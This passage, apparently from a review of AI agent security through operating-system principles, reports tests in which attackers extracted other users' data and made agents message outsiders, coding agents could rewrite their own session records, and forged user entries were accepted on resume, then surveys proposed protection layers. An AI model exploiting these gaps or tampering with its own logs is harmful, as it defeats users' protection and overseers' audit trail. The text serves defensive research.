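| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Nanobot did as well as the agent designed for security, which gives some support to economy of mechanism. However, the comparison overstates Nanobot's default security, because the researchers switched on a sandbox that is normally off, and all five attacks aimed at sandboxing failed. On all four agents, one chat user could extract another's data, and an attacker could make the agent message people outside the conversation. An operating system would run two users' programs as separate processes, but these agents had no equivalent separation.

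Li and colleagues looked in current agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found 11 in essentially the same form. For another 26, the function existed, but its protection depended on the model or on a check that another route bypassed. Fourteen worked differently, and 65 were missing. Only four of the 11 direct equivalents were protections, and all four applied at the boundary between the agent and the computer it runs on.

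These totals are a rough guide. The researchers judged 84 mechanisms by analyzing documentation and design. They tested 25 and changed two verdicts as a result. The count weights a missing debugging tool the same as a missing privilege boundary. The computer's own operating system can also supply some protections from outside, such as a memory limit.

An operating system can keep its log where the programs it records cannot change it, but in the tests, Claude Code and Codex could both rewrite their own session records in their least restricted mode. All three coding tools also loaded a forged entry as a message from the user when they resumed a session. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of relying on records to reveal a break-in, because a clever attacker can remove the evidence.

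Several proposals would add the missing protections in a new layer. Zou and colleagues propose a mandatory layer that verifies who is acting, labels incoming text, tracks the origin of memories, and connects each permitted action to the system calls it should produce. They list a diagnosis, a design, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems as their contributions, but no experiment. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) also adds checks on the meaning of actions, but leaves final enforcement on each computer to the conventional operating system.

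Tallam has tested one part of such a design, the policy engine. It made decisions in a few millionths of a second and restricted delegated authority correctly in every trial. Such checks therefore need not slow an agent down, but Tallam has not tested the complete system with a live agent, so its effect on real attacks and tasks is unknown.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes Aura, a system for mobile devices whose design is the closest to Hardy's capabilities. An agent in Aura cannot perform any operation with side effects until a deterministic manager gives it a temporary capability token. If a token covers one message to one person, the agent cannot use it to write to anyone else. The manager still needs a rule for deciding whether to issue that token to an agent that has just read a stranger's e-mail.
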